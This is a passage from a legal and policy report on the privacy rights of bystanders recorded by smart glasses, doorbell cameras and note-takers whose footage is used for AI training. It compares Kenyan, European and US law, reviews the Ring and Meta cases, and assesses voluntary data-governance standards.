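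After the Swedish reports, the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan rights group, filed a complaint against Meta's use of the recordings. According to Nation, the complaint alleged unlawful processing at Sama's premises and asked for an audit of past processing. Mutisi reported that the group wanted a result within 90 days, or by early June. Tongola (2026) reports in *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* that when the regulator confirmed its investigation on 31 March, it promised to publish the findings. The regulator does not appear to have published any by early December.

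In November the government nominated Lydia Chelagat to succeed Immaculate Kassait as data commissioner, subject to vetting by the National Assembly (Ngugi (2026), in *Lydia Chelagat Nominated as Kenya’s Data Commissioner to Succeed Immaculate Kassait*). If the regulator finds a breach, the Act caps the fine at 5 million shillings, roughly $39,000, or 1% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower. An order to stop processing or delete recordings would affect Meta more than the fine.

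### What a vendor owes a bystander after a leak

Suppose an annotator in Nairobi posts the bedroom video in a private group and the vendor finds out at noon on a Monday. Under the Kenyan guidance, the vendor has 48 hours, until noon on Wednesday, to tell its client. If the vendor takes the full 48 hours, the client has until noon on Saturday, 72 hours later, to tell the regulator. The GDPR also gives the client 72 hours, but it requires the vendor to report "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours.

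These deadlines start only when a company learns of the leak, so even strict ones would have done little for the people in the Roomba pictures.

The rules also don't cover everything a bystander would regard as a leak. A breach means a failure of security, such as unauthorised access, but an annotator who watches the woman undress because the client sent the clip for labelling has authorised access. The client may have broken the law by sending the clip, but it probably doesn't have to notify her of a breach unless sending it was itself a security failure.

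If a leak is likely to create a high risk for the woman, the GDPR requires the client to tell her, but the client may not know who she is. It could ask the wearer of the glasses, whose account it has, but the wearer may be her husband. He might not pass the message on, and contacting him could endanger her if he had filmed her on purpose. Searching for her with face recognition would be a further intrusion, and the GDPR does not oblige companies to collect extra data just to identify someone.

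When contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, the client has to make a public announcement or do something equally effective. An announcement could name the product, the period and the kind of scene, but hardly anyone would recognise herself in "a woman in a bedroom in spring 2025". The client must still notify the regulator, which can check whether the client has deleted the copies within its reach.

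Kenya's Act more explicitly releases the company from notifying people it can't identify, so most bystanders would not be told.

A bystander who does find out can claim compensation from the client or the vendor under Article 82 of the GDPR. The client is liable for unlawful processing in which it was involved. The vendor is liable only if it broke a duty that the law places on processors or ignored the client's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was in no way responsible. In 2024 the Court of Justice held, in a case against the German legal database company juris, that a company can't avoid liability simply by blaming an employee who disobeyed instructions.

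If the vendor and the client are both responsible, each owes the full compensation. Suppose a court awards the woman €2,000 and considers the vendor 75% responsible. She can collect all €2,000 from the client, which can then recover €1,500 from the vendor. If the vendor goes into liquidation, as Sama did, and has no money left, the client bears the loss instead of the woman.

The woman has to prove that she suffered damage, but it need not be serious, and a well-founded fear of misuse can count. Awards may be small. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that €100 could be enough for the mere loss of control over data scraped from Facebook. A leaked bedroom video should bring a much larger award, but many people would not sue a company on another continent to get it.

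Claims for damages in Kenya are also uncertain. In November 2026 the High Court set aside the regulator's order that a clinic pay 1.25 million shillings over a camera in an examination room, because the clinic had not had a hearing. The judge also said that the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages (Rijo, 2026, *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*). The order about the camera still stands, and the complaint returns to the regulator in January 2027.

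### Voluntary guidance on choosing vendors

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, has published guidelines for companies that buy annotation work. It asks them to:

- pay workers above the local living wage
- run a pilot before the full project
- choose workers who suit the task
- give tested instructions and training
- set up regular communication with the workers

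None of the five points mentions the people in the data, and neither do the five principles of Fairwork, a research project that rates platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and workers' representation. These documents respond to the exploitation of annotators, and a company can follow them fully while its well-paid staff label recordings of strangers who know nothing about it.

Some of the advice would still help bystanders. Before a client sent a vendor millions of clips from smart glasses, a pilot with a few hundred would probably show how often the blurring fails, and might turn up intimate scenes. Regular communication with annotators could also give them the help that the Venezuelan workers looked for on Facebook, and a way to report recordings that nobody should have sent them.

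## United States law and voluntary data-governance standards

A European company needs a legal basis for every use of a recognisable picture. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so a company there may train on a stranger's picture unless a specific rule forbids it. Whether a bystander has a claim depends mainly on the state, whether the device recorded sound, and whether software measured their face.

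### Filming in public

Filming a street is generally legal in the United States. The First Amendment protects gathering information as well as publishing it, and several federal appeals courts have applied it to filming in public. In *Glik v. Cunniffe* (2011), one of these courts sided with a man whom Boston police had arrested for filming officers with his phone.

A person can sue over "intrusion upon seclusion", which means intruding on someone's private affairs in a way that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. Photographing someone on a public street normally doesn't qualify, so the man crossing the street in the Lyon example would lose in most states. The woman filmed undressing by a pair of glasses would have a much stronger case because she was in her bedroom. But the intrusion has to be intentional, and her husband may have left the glasses on by accident. The manufacturer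 could say it did not know what the clip contained, an excuse that weakens once annotators have reported such clips.

Brian Hall, a privacy lawyer, thinks the people filmed by smart glasses are at greatest risk and that American privacy laws were designed for the wearers, who can manage their own data (Gioino, 2026, *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses*). He is broadly right, though a few laws protect people whether or not they are customers.

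### Recording conversations

The federal Wiretap Act allows someone to record a conversation if one participant consents. A person wearing a camera who talks to a waiter is a participant, so the wearer's own consent is enough. If two guests at the next table are talking to each other and neither has consented, the Act can protect them, but only if the recording was intentional and they could reasonably expect that nobody would intercept their words. Two people talking quietly on a park bench have a better claim than two people shouting in a crowded café.

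About a dozen states, including California, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require every participant's consent to record a conversation. In California this applies to confidential conversations, and a person recorded illegally can claim $5,000 per violation without proving loss. Massachusetts forbids secretly recording people's words even where they have little expectation of privacy. A recording might not be secret if people can see and understand the recording light, so the weak light on Meta's glasses could matter in court there.

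These laws cover sound, so they give no protection against a silent picture.

### When the maker of a recording tool counts as an eavesdropper

California also forbids outsiders to listen in on a conversation without everyone's consent. Companies that supply recording software argue that they are not outsiders, because their software is only a tool of the person using it, like a tape recorder. Some courts accept this argument unless the company uses the recordings for its own purposes, while others reject it if the company is able to do so.

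AI training is one of the uses of a recording that can make a supplier an outsider to the conversation. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge allowed a suit over call-centre software to proceed because Google could allegedly train its models on the calls. In November 2025, another federal court in California refused to dismiss a similar suit against Invoca, whose software records calls to its business customers. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that courts have ruled both ways and that no clear rule has emerged.

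In 2025, Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued the company under federal and California law over a Zoom call that February on which another participant used its note-taker. According to his complaint, Otter asks the account holder for permission and leaves it to that person to ask everyone else. Otter says it removes identifying information from recordings before it trains on them. Brewer objects that the company doesn't explain how, and that conversations are hard to make anonymous. Other people then filed similar suits. The court does not appear to have decided whether Otter broke the law.

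Brewer has two advantages over someone recorded on the street. He knows which call he was on and who used the software, so he can show that he was recorded. He also never accepted Otter's terms, so an arbitration clause in them should not bind him.

Non-users may have a third advantage. According to the litigation lawyer Wen, a court in a different AI privacy case ruled that the plaintiffs could not seek an order against future harm, partly because they could switch off the feature at issue. That reasoning should not defeat a bystander's claim, because a bystander can't switch off a stranger's glasses. But the plaintiffs also lost because they described what the tool could do without showing what it had done, and a bystander would have more difficulty showing what it had done.

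### Illinois's law on face templates

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 gives non-users some of the strongest rights in the country because its protections are not limited to a company's customers. Before a company collects a fingerprint, a voiceprint or a "scan of hand or face geometry", it must tell the person in writing why it wants the data and how long it will keep them, and obtain a written release. The law does not treat an ordinary photograph as biometric data. Anyone whose rights a company breaches can sue for $1,000 if it was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that a 14-year-old whose thumbprint an amusement park had scanned did not have to prove any harm beyond the breach itself.

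The most useful case for bystanders is *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends had uploaded photos of him. Facebook's software turned every face in an uploaded photo into a vector, called a face signature, and compared it with the stored templates of users who had allowed face recognition. A lower court thought it unreasonable to expect Facebook to get consent from strangers. The appeals court disagreed, holding that the law protects non-users too. Zellmer still lost, because the law covers only vectors that can identify a person and the court found that a face signature could not identify him.

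Under this ruling, a company that detects faces in order to blur them probably needs no release. The unactivated system in Meta's glasses app would have been legally riskier, since it was built to store the vectors of unknown faces and match them later. Meta could reply that the vectors would have stayed on the wearer's phone. In 2022 an Illinois appeals court accepted a similar argument from Apple about the face data that iPhones store to unlock themselves. But iPhone owners, unlike passers-by, scan their own faces and can delete the data.

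Under a 2023 ruling, each scan of a person's face was a separate breach. If a company negligently scanned someone's face 50 times, that person could recover up to $50,000. Since a 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method, which reduces the sum to $1,000. A million people with the same claim would still be owed $1 billion.

Plaintiffs in an Illinois suit accuse Meta of taking face data from photos on Facebook and Instagram to train its AI models. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argues that the plaintiffs can't show it used their specific photos, and that it is exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary. If the exemption argument succeeds, Meta could escape the Illinois law altogether. The argument about specific photos would be even stronger against a passer-by, who doesn't have a copy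 of the picture.

Texas also requires notice and consent before a business captures face geometry, but only the attorney general can sue. Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation, and Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 over Facebook's old face recognition system. The state's attorney general is investigating Meta's glasses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Glasses Create Biometric Gray Area for Privacy Enforcers* (2026).

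These laws have already protected people who never heard of them, such as couriers in Chicago, without their having to do anything. When Ring introduced Familiar Faces, a feature that recognises visitors, in December 2025, it left out Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon, which has its own restrictions.

### State privacy acts

About twenty states have general privacy acts. Most protect the state's residents, whether or not they are customers. California's act defines a consumer as a resident, so a Californian filmed by a stranger's smart glasses has rights against the company that receives the recording.

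The California Consumer Privacy Act gives bystanders limited rights. Californians can stop a company from selling their data, but they have no general right to stop it from training its own models on that data. The right to deletion covers data that a company collected "from" the person, which raises a question similar to the one in the European dispute about body cameras. The act says that collecting includes observing someone's behaviour, so a bystander has a reasonable argument that the right applies, though a company could reply that it got the picture from the camera's wearer. The company also has to match a deletion request to the right person, and it need not collect more data to do so.

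California's act does not cover publicly available information, but biometric data that a company collected without the person's knowledge does not count as publicly available. Most other states require consent for data that identify someone by their face, but this rule does not cover ordinary photos and videos.

Enforcement is mostly up to state officials. Californians can sue on their own only over certain data breaches, so someone whose picture a company merely trains on has to rely on the regulator.

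### The Ring case

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

The FTC used this ban against Ring in May 2023. According to its complaint, Ring had given every employee and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine full access to all customers' videos, whether or not they needed it for their work. Before July 2017, staff could also download the videos and share them. That summer, one employee watched thousands of recordings from at least 81 women, searching for cameras with names such as "Master Bathroom". A colleague reported him, but a supervisor at first treated the behaviour as normal. Ring dismissed him after a supervisor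 noticed that he was watching only videos of women he found attractive. The company then restricted access, but it could not say how many others had done the same because it had not monitored who watched which videos.

The second accusation was that people reviewed customers' videos to help train Ring's algorithms, and that until January 2018 the company did not properly tell customers or ask for their consent. Its terms mentioned only "product improvement and development". The complaint also said that weak security had let hackers into customers' cameras, and that some hackers used the cameras to threaten people in their homes.

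Ring denied breaking the law and said it had fixed the problems years earlier. Under the settlement, it paid $5.8 million and had to:

- delete videos and face data that it had obtained before 2018, together with anything it had derived from them
- delete the data, models and algorithms that it had built from videos it had reviewed unlawfully
- set up a privacy and security programme with strict limits on human review

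In 2024 the FTC sent $5.6 million of the money from Ring to 117,044 customers, about $48 each. Couriers and neighbours in the videos got nothing. They did benefit from the deletion of face data, which came from everyone who appeared on camera. But the order was based on what Ring had told its customers. If Ring had clearly asked customers for permission and received it, this part of the case would have been much weaker, even though couriers would still not have known how the videos were used.

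The ban on unfair practices could protect non-users more directly, because it applies even when a company has made no promise. In December 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using face recognition that wrongly marked shoppers, who had not accepted any terms, as likely thieves. Rite Aid agreed not to use the technology for surveillance for five years and to delete the images and the algorithms it had built from them. A passer-by could argue that the harm from AI training is just as hard to avoid. Substantial harm would be difficult to prove for an ordinary street picture and much easier for a bedroom video.

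Children have somewhat more protection. On the day it announced the Ring case, the FTC accused Amazon of keeping children's recordings from its Alexa assistant for too long, partly to improve its algorithms. Amazon paid $25 million and may not train on the recordings it had to delete. The law behind the Alexa case requires a parent's consent when an online service knowingly collects data from a child under 13. It usually wouldn't cover a visiting child whom the service doesn't recognise as a child.

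EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, wrote to the FTC in February 2026 about Meta's plans for face recognition in its glasses. The FTC does not appear to have acted against the glasses.

### The class action over Meta's glasses

On 4 March 2026, days after the Swedish investigation, Gina Bartone and Mateo Canu sued Meta and Luxottica of America, which makes the frames, in federal court in San Francisco. Three weeks later, Clarkson Law Firm's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) raised the number of named plaintiffs to 19 and divided them into two groups:

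- Buyers say they paid more for the glasses because Meta advertised them as "designed for privacy, controlled by you".
- Users say that Meta intercepted their private moments and sent them to contractors to train its models.

The complaint alleges that Meta also compromised the privacy of bystanders, but at that point it made no claims on their behalf. Its main argument would not have helped them, because bystanders had not relied on an advertisement or overpaid for a product. As heise's *Meta Ray-Bans* notes, the American suit and the British inquiry were about what Meta had told its customers. Neither addressed whether Meta could be stopped from sharing the recordings at all.

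Other people filed similar suits. Steven Beltran and two others also sued Sama in their *Class Action Complaint* (2026). In his *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Tim Burman relies partly on California's wiretap law and alleges that Meta also deprived buyers' children of their privacy, which at least brings other household members into the dispute.

In July Judge Edward Chen chose three law firms to lead the combined case, according to Daily Journal's *Chen taps Cotchett team to lead Meta AI glasses privacy class action* (2026). On 31 August the plaintiffs filed a new complaint with a separate class of bystanders. They argue that someone who notices the glasses and agrees to be recorded still "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data" (quoted by Hong), because Meta neither tells bystanders what happens to the recordings nor asks their permission. This is close to the EDPB's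 reasoning, but the plaintiffs have to make the argument through American legal claims such as wiretapping and invasion of privacy.

Meta says it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them. It can defend itself against wearers by pointing to terms that mention manual review, and Hall considers its liability uncertain partly for that reason. It can't use those terms against people who never accepted them. It could argue that bystanders in public have little expectation of privacy, that any recording of them was accidental, and that they can't show they are in the data. The last argument is a particular problem for a class action, because the court has to know roughly who belongs to the class. Meta's records could show when and where a pair of glasses sent a picture, but not who was in it.

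Another user claims in a lawsuit that his glasses recorded conversations although he had not said the trigger words, according to Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says*. If he is right, the people he was talking to had even less chance to know they were being recorded. But the Hamburg investigators found that false activations were rare, and a mistake is hard to call intentional wiretapping unless the company knew about it and kept the recordings anyway.

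*New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (Sellers, 2026) describes a lawsuit that combines wiretap claims with the theory that the glasses are a defective product. That theory could help bystanders. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a case about a crash caused by a defective car, California's supreme court held that injured bystanders can sue a manufacturer just as customers can. The court reasoned that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as customers, since they have no chance to inspect the product before it harms them. However, product liability was developed for physical injuries, and courts may refuse to extend it to a loss of privacy.

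The latest important ruling seems to be the choice of lead lawyers. As of early December, Judge Chen did not appear to have decided whether the bystanders' claims can proceed. According to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*, lawyers at Barnes & Thornburg expect the bystander class to test whether privacy laws and product notices adequately address risks to non-users.

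### The senators' questions and new bills

In a letter to Meta on 28 October 2026, Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey accepted that people may have to review a recording to provide a service that the person in it asked for. They called showing strangers the intimate moments of unsuspecting people for AI training "quite another" matter. They also argued that keeping such recordings for training gives others more time to steal or misuse them (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*).

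The senators asked which images Meta trains on, how it avoids capturing and processing intimate ones, whether it had assessed the risk of voyeurism, and whether people can have biometric and other data from the glasses deleted. Meta had until 25 November to answer (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*). No answer appears to have become public. A letter from two senators has no legal force, and only a committee could compel Meta to reply.

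Senator Markey's office (2026) had published a similar letter in March, asking how Meta would obtain "affirmative express consent" from everyone whose biometric data the glasses capture, including bystanders. A company could hardly get such consent in a busy street, so a law requiring it would effectively ban face recognition there. In an August letter, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) and other signatories went beyond faces, arguing that walking through a neighbourhood is not "blanket permission for those experiences to become commercial training data". American courts often ask what people reasonably expect, so companies could weaken such claims over time by making training on street pictures normal.

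The federal bill most relevant to bystanders is the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025. It would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data without their express prior consent. It does not appear to have passed, and it will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Pennsylvania lawmakers will have to reintroduce their bill on recording lights if it did not pass before the state's two-year session ended on 30 November. The lights would alert people to a recording, but the bill would not restrict the use of that recording to train AI.

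### What voluntary standards say about non-users

Where the law leaves gaps, companies can follow voluntary standards. The most relevant are the 2020 Privacy Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), 27701 on privacy management and 42001 on AI management. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has published Privacy Guidelines and AI Principles. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, lists questions that the makers of a dataset should answer in writing.

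| Document | Relevant wording | Does it cover bystanders? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Privacy Framework | Organisations list "categories of individuals (e.g., customers, employees or prospective employees, consumers)" | Possible, but not among the examples |
| ISO 27701 | Duties towards the "PII principal", the person the data are about | Yes, without naming them |
| ISO 42001 | Assess the "impact on individuals or groups of individuals" | Yes, without naming them |
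| OECD Privacy Guidelines | Collect data "where appropriate, with the knowledge or consent of the data subject" | Yes, without naming them |
| OECD AI Principles | Stakeholders include people "affected by, AI systems, directly or indirectly" | Yes, as people affected |
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | "Were the individuals in question notified about the data collection?" | Yes, if they are in the data |

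None of these documents has a separate category for people recorded by someone else's device. The definitions in the OECD's AI Principles come closest, but the Principles are mainly meant to let people challenge an AI system's output. A man recorded while crossing the street objects to the use of his picture as training material, not to what the assistant told the wearer.

*Datasheets for Datasets* is the most useful voluntary standard in practice because it asks about each dataset individually, including whether the people in it consented, how they can withdraw consent, and whether anyone can identify them. A maker of camera glasses that answered honestly would have to write that it had notified only the wearers. The questions are meant to make people think before they collect data, but an answer of "no" does not stop the project.

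In its framework, NIST asks organisations to consider how visible their processing is "to individuals and third parties", which is relevant to cameras that look like ordinary glasses. But a company that copies the framework's examples of affected people into its records might never ask who else is in the pictures. The simplest remedy would be to add "people recorded by customers' devices" to those examples.

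An outside auditor can certify a company under either ISO standard. The company decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so a certificate for its cloud service may exclude the annotation of recordings. A bystander would have to read the certificate's scope to know whether it covers annotation. The auditor mostly checks that the company has assessed its risks and follows its own procedures, and ISO 42001 sets no limit on the risk a company may pose to bystanders.

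Voluntary standards can have legal effects. Tennessee's privacy act gives companies a defence if their privacy programme reasonably follows NIST's framework. If a company claims to follow a standard and doesn't, the FTC can treat the claim as deceptive. California law goes further and, since January 2026, has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. A bystander could learn from the summary that the data contains personal information, but not whether any of it is theirs.

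### The same clip in Lyon, Chicago and San Francisco

Suppose the woman's question about the building produces a ten-second clip with sound. The clip shows the man's face and records part of his quiet conversation with his sister about an illness. The company keeps the clip and trains on it.

| | Lyon | Chicago | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming him | Outside the GDPR if purely private | Lawful | Lawful |
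| Recording his conversation | Can be a crime if the words were private and the recording deliberate | Can be illegal if secret and the conversation private | Can be illegal if the conversation was confidential |
| Training on his picture | Needs a legal basis, which the EDPB considers hard to justify | No general ban | No general ban, but the company has to disclose what it collects |
| Making a template to identify him | Needs explicit consent or another narrow exception | Needs a written release | Needs notice, and he can limit some uses |
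| Having the clip deleted | Yes, if the processing was unlawful | No general right | Possibly |
| Suing on his own | For damage he can prove | $1,000 or more over a template | $5,000 over the conversation |

The largest difference is in the third row. In Lyon the company has to justify its training before it starts. In Chicago it could delete the sound, make no face template and train on the rest of the clip, and the man would probably have no claim. Blurring his face first would lower the company's risk in all three cities.

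American law protects fewer aspects of the clip but can make a breach far more expensive. The German court suggested €100 for lost control over data, a tenth of the minimum in Illinois, where the man would not have to prove any damage. This is why companies have switched off face recognition in some American states but still train on ordinary pictures.

European regulators can demand a company's training records on their own initiative, while plaintiffs in the United States can usually demand internal documents once a judge has let their claims proceed. Judge Chen's decision on the bystanders' claims could therefore determine whether outsiders learn how many bystanders are in the pictures Meta has trained on.
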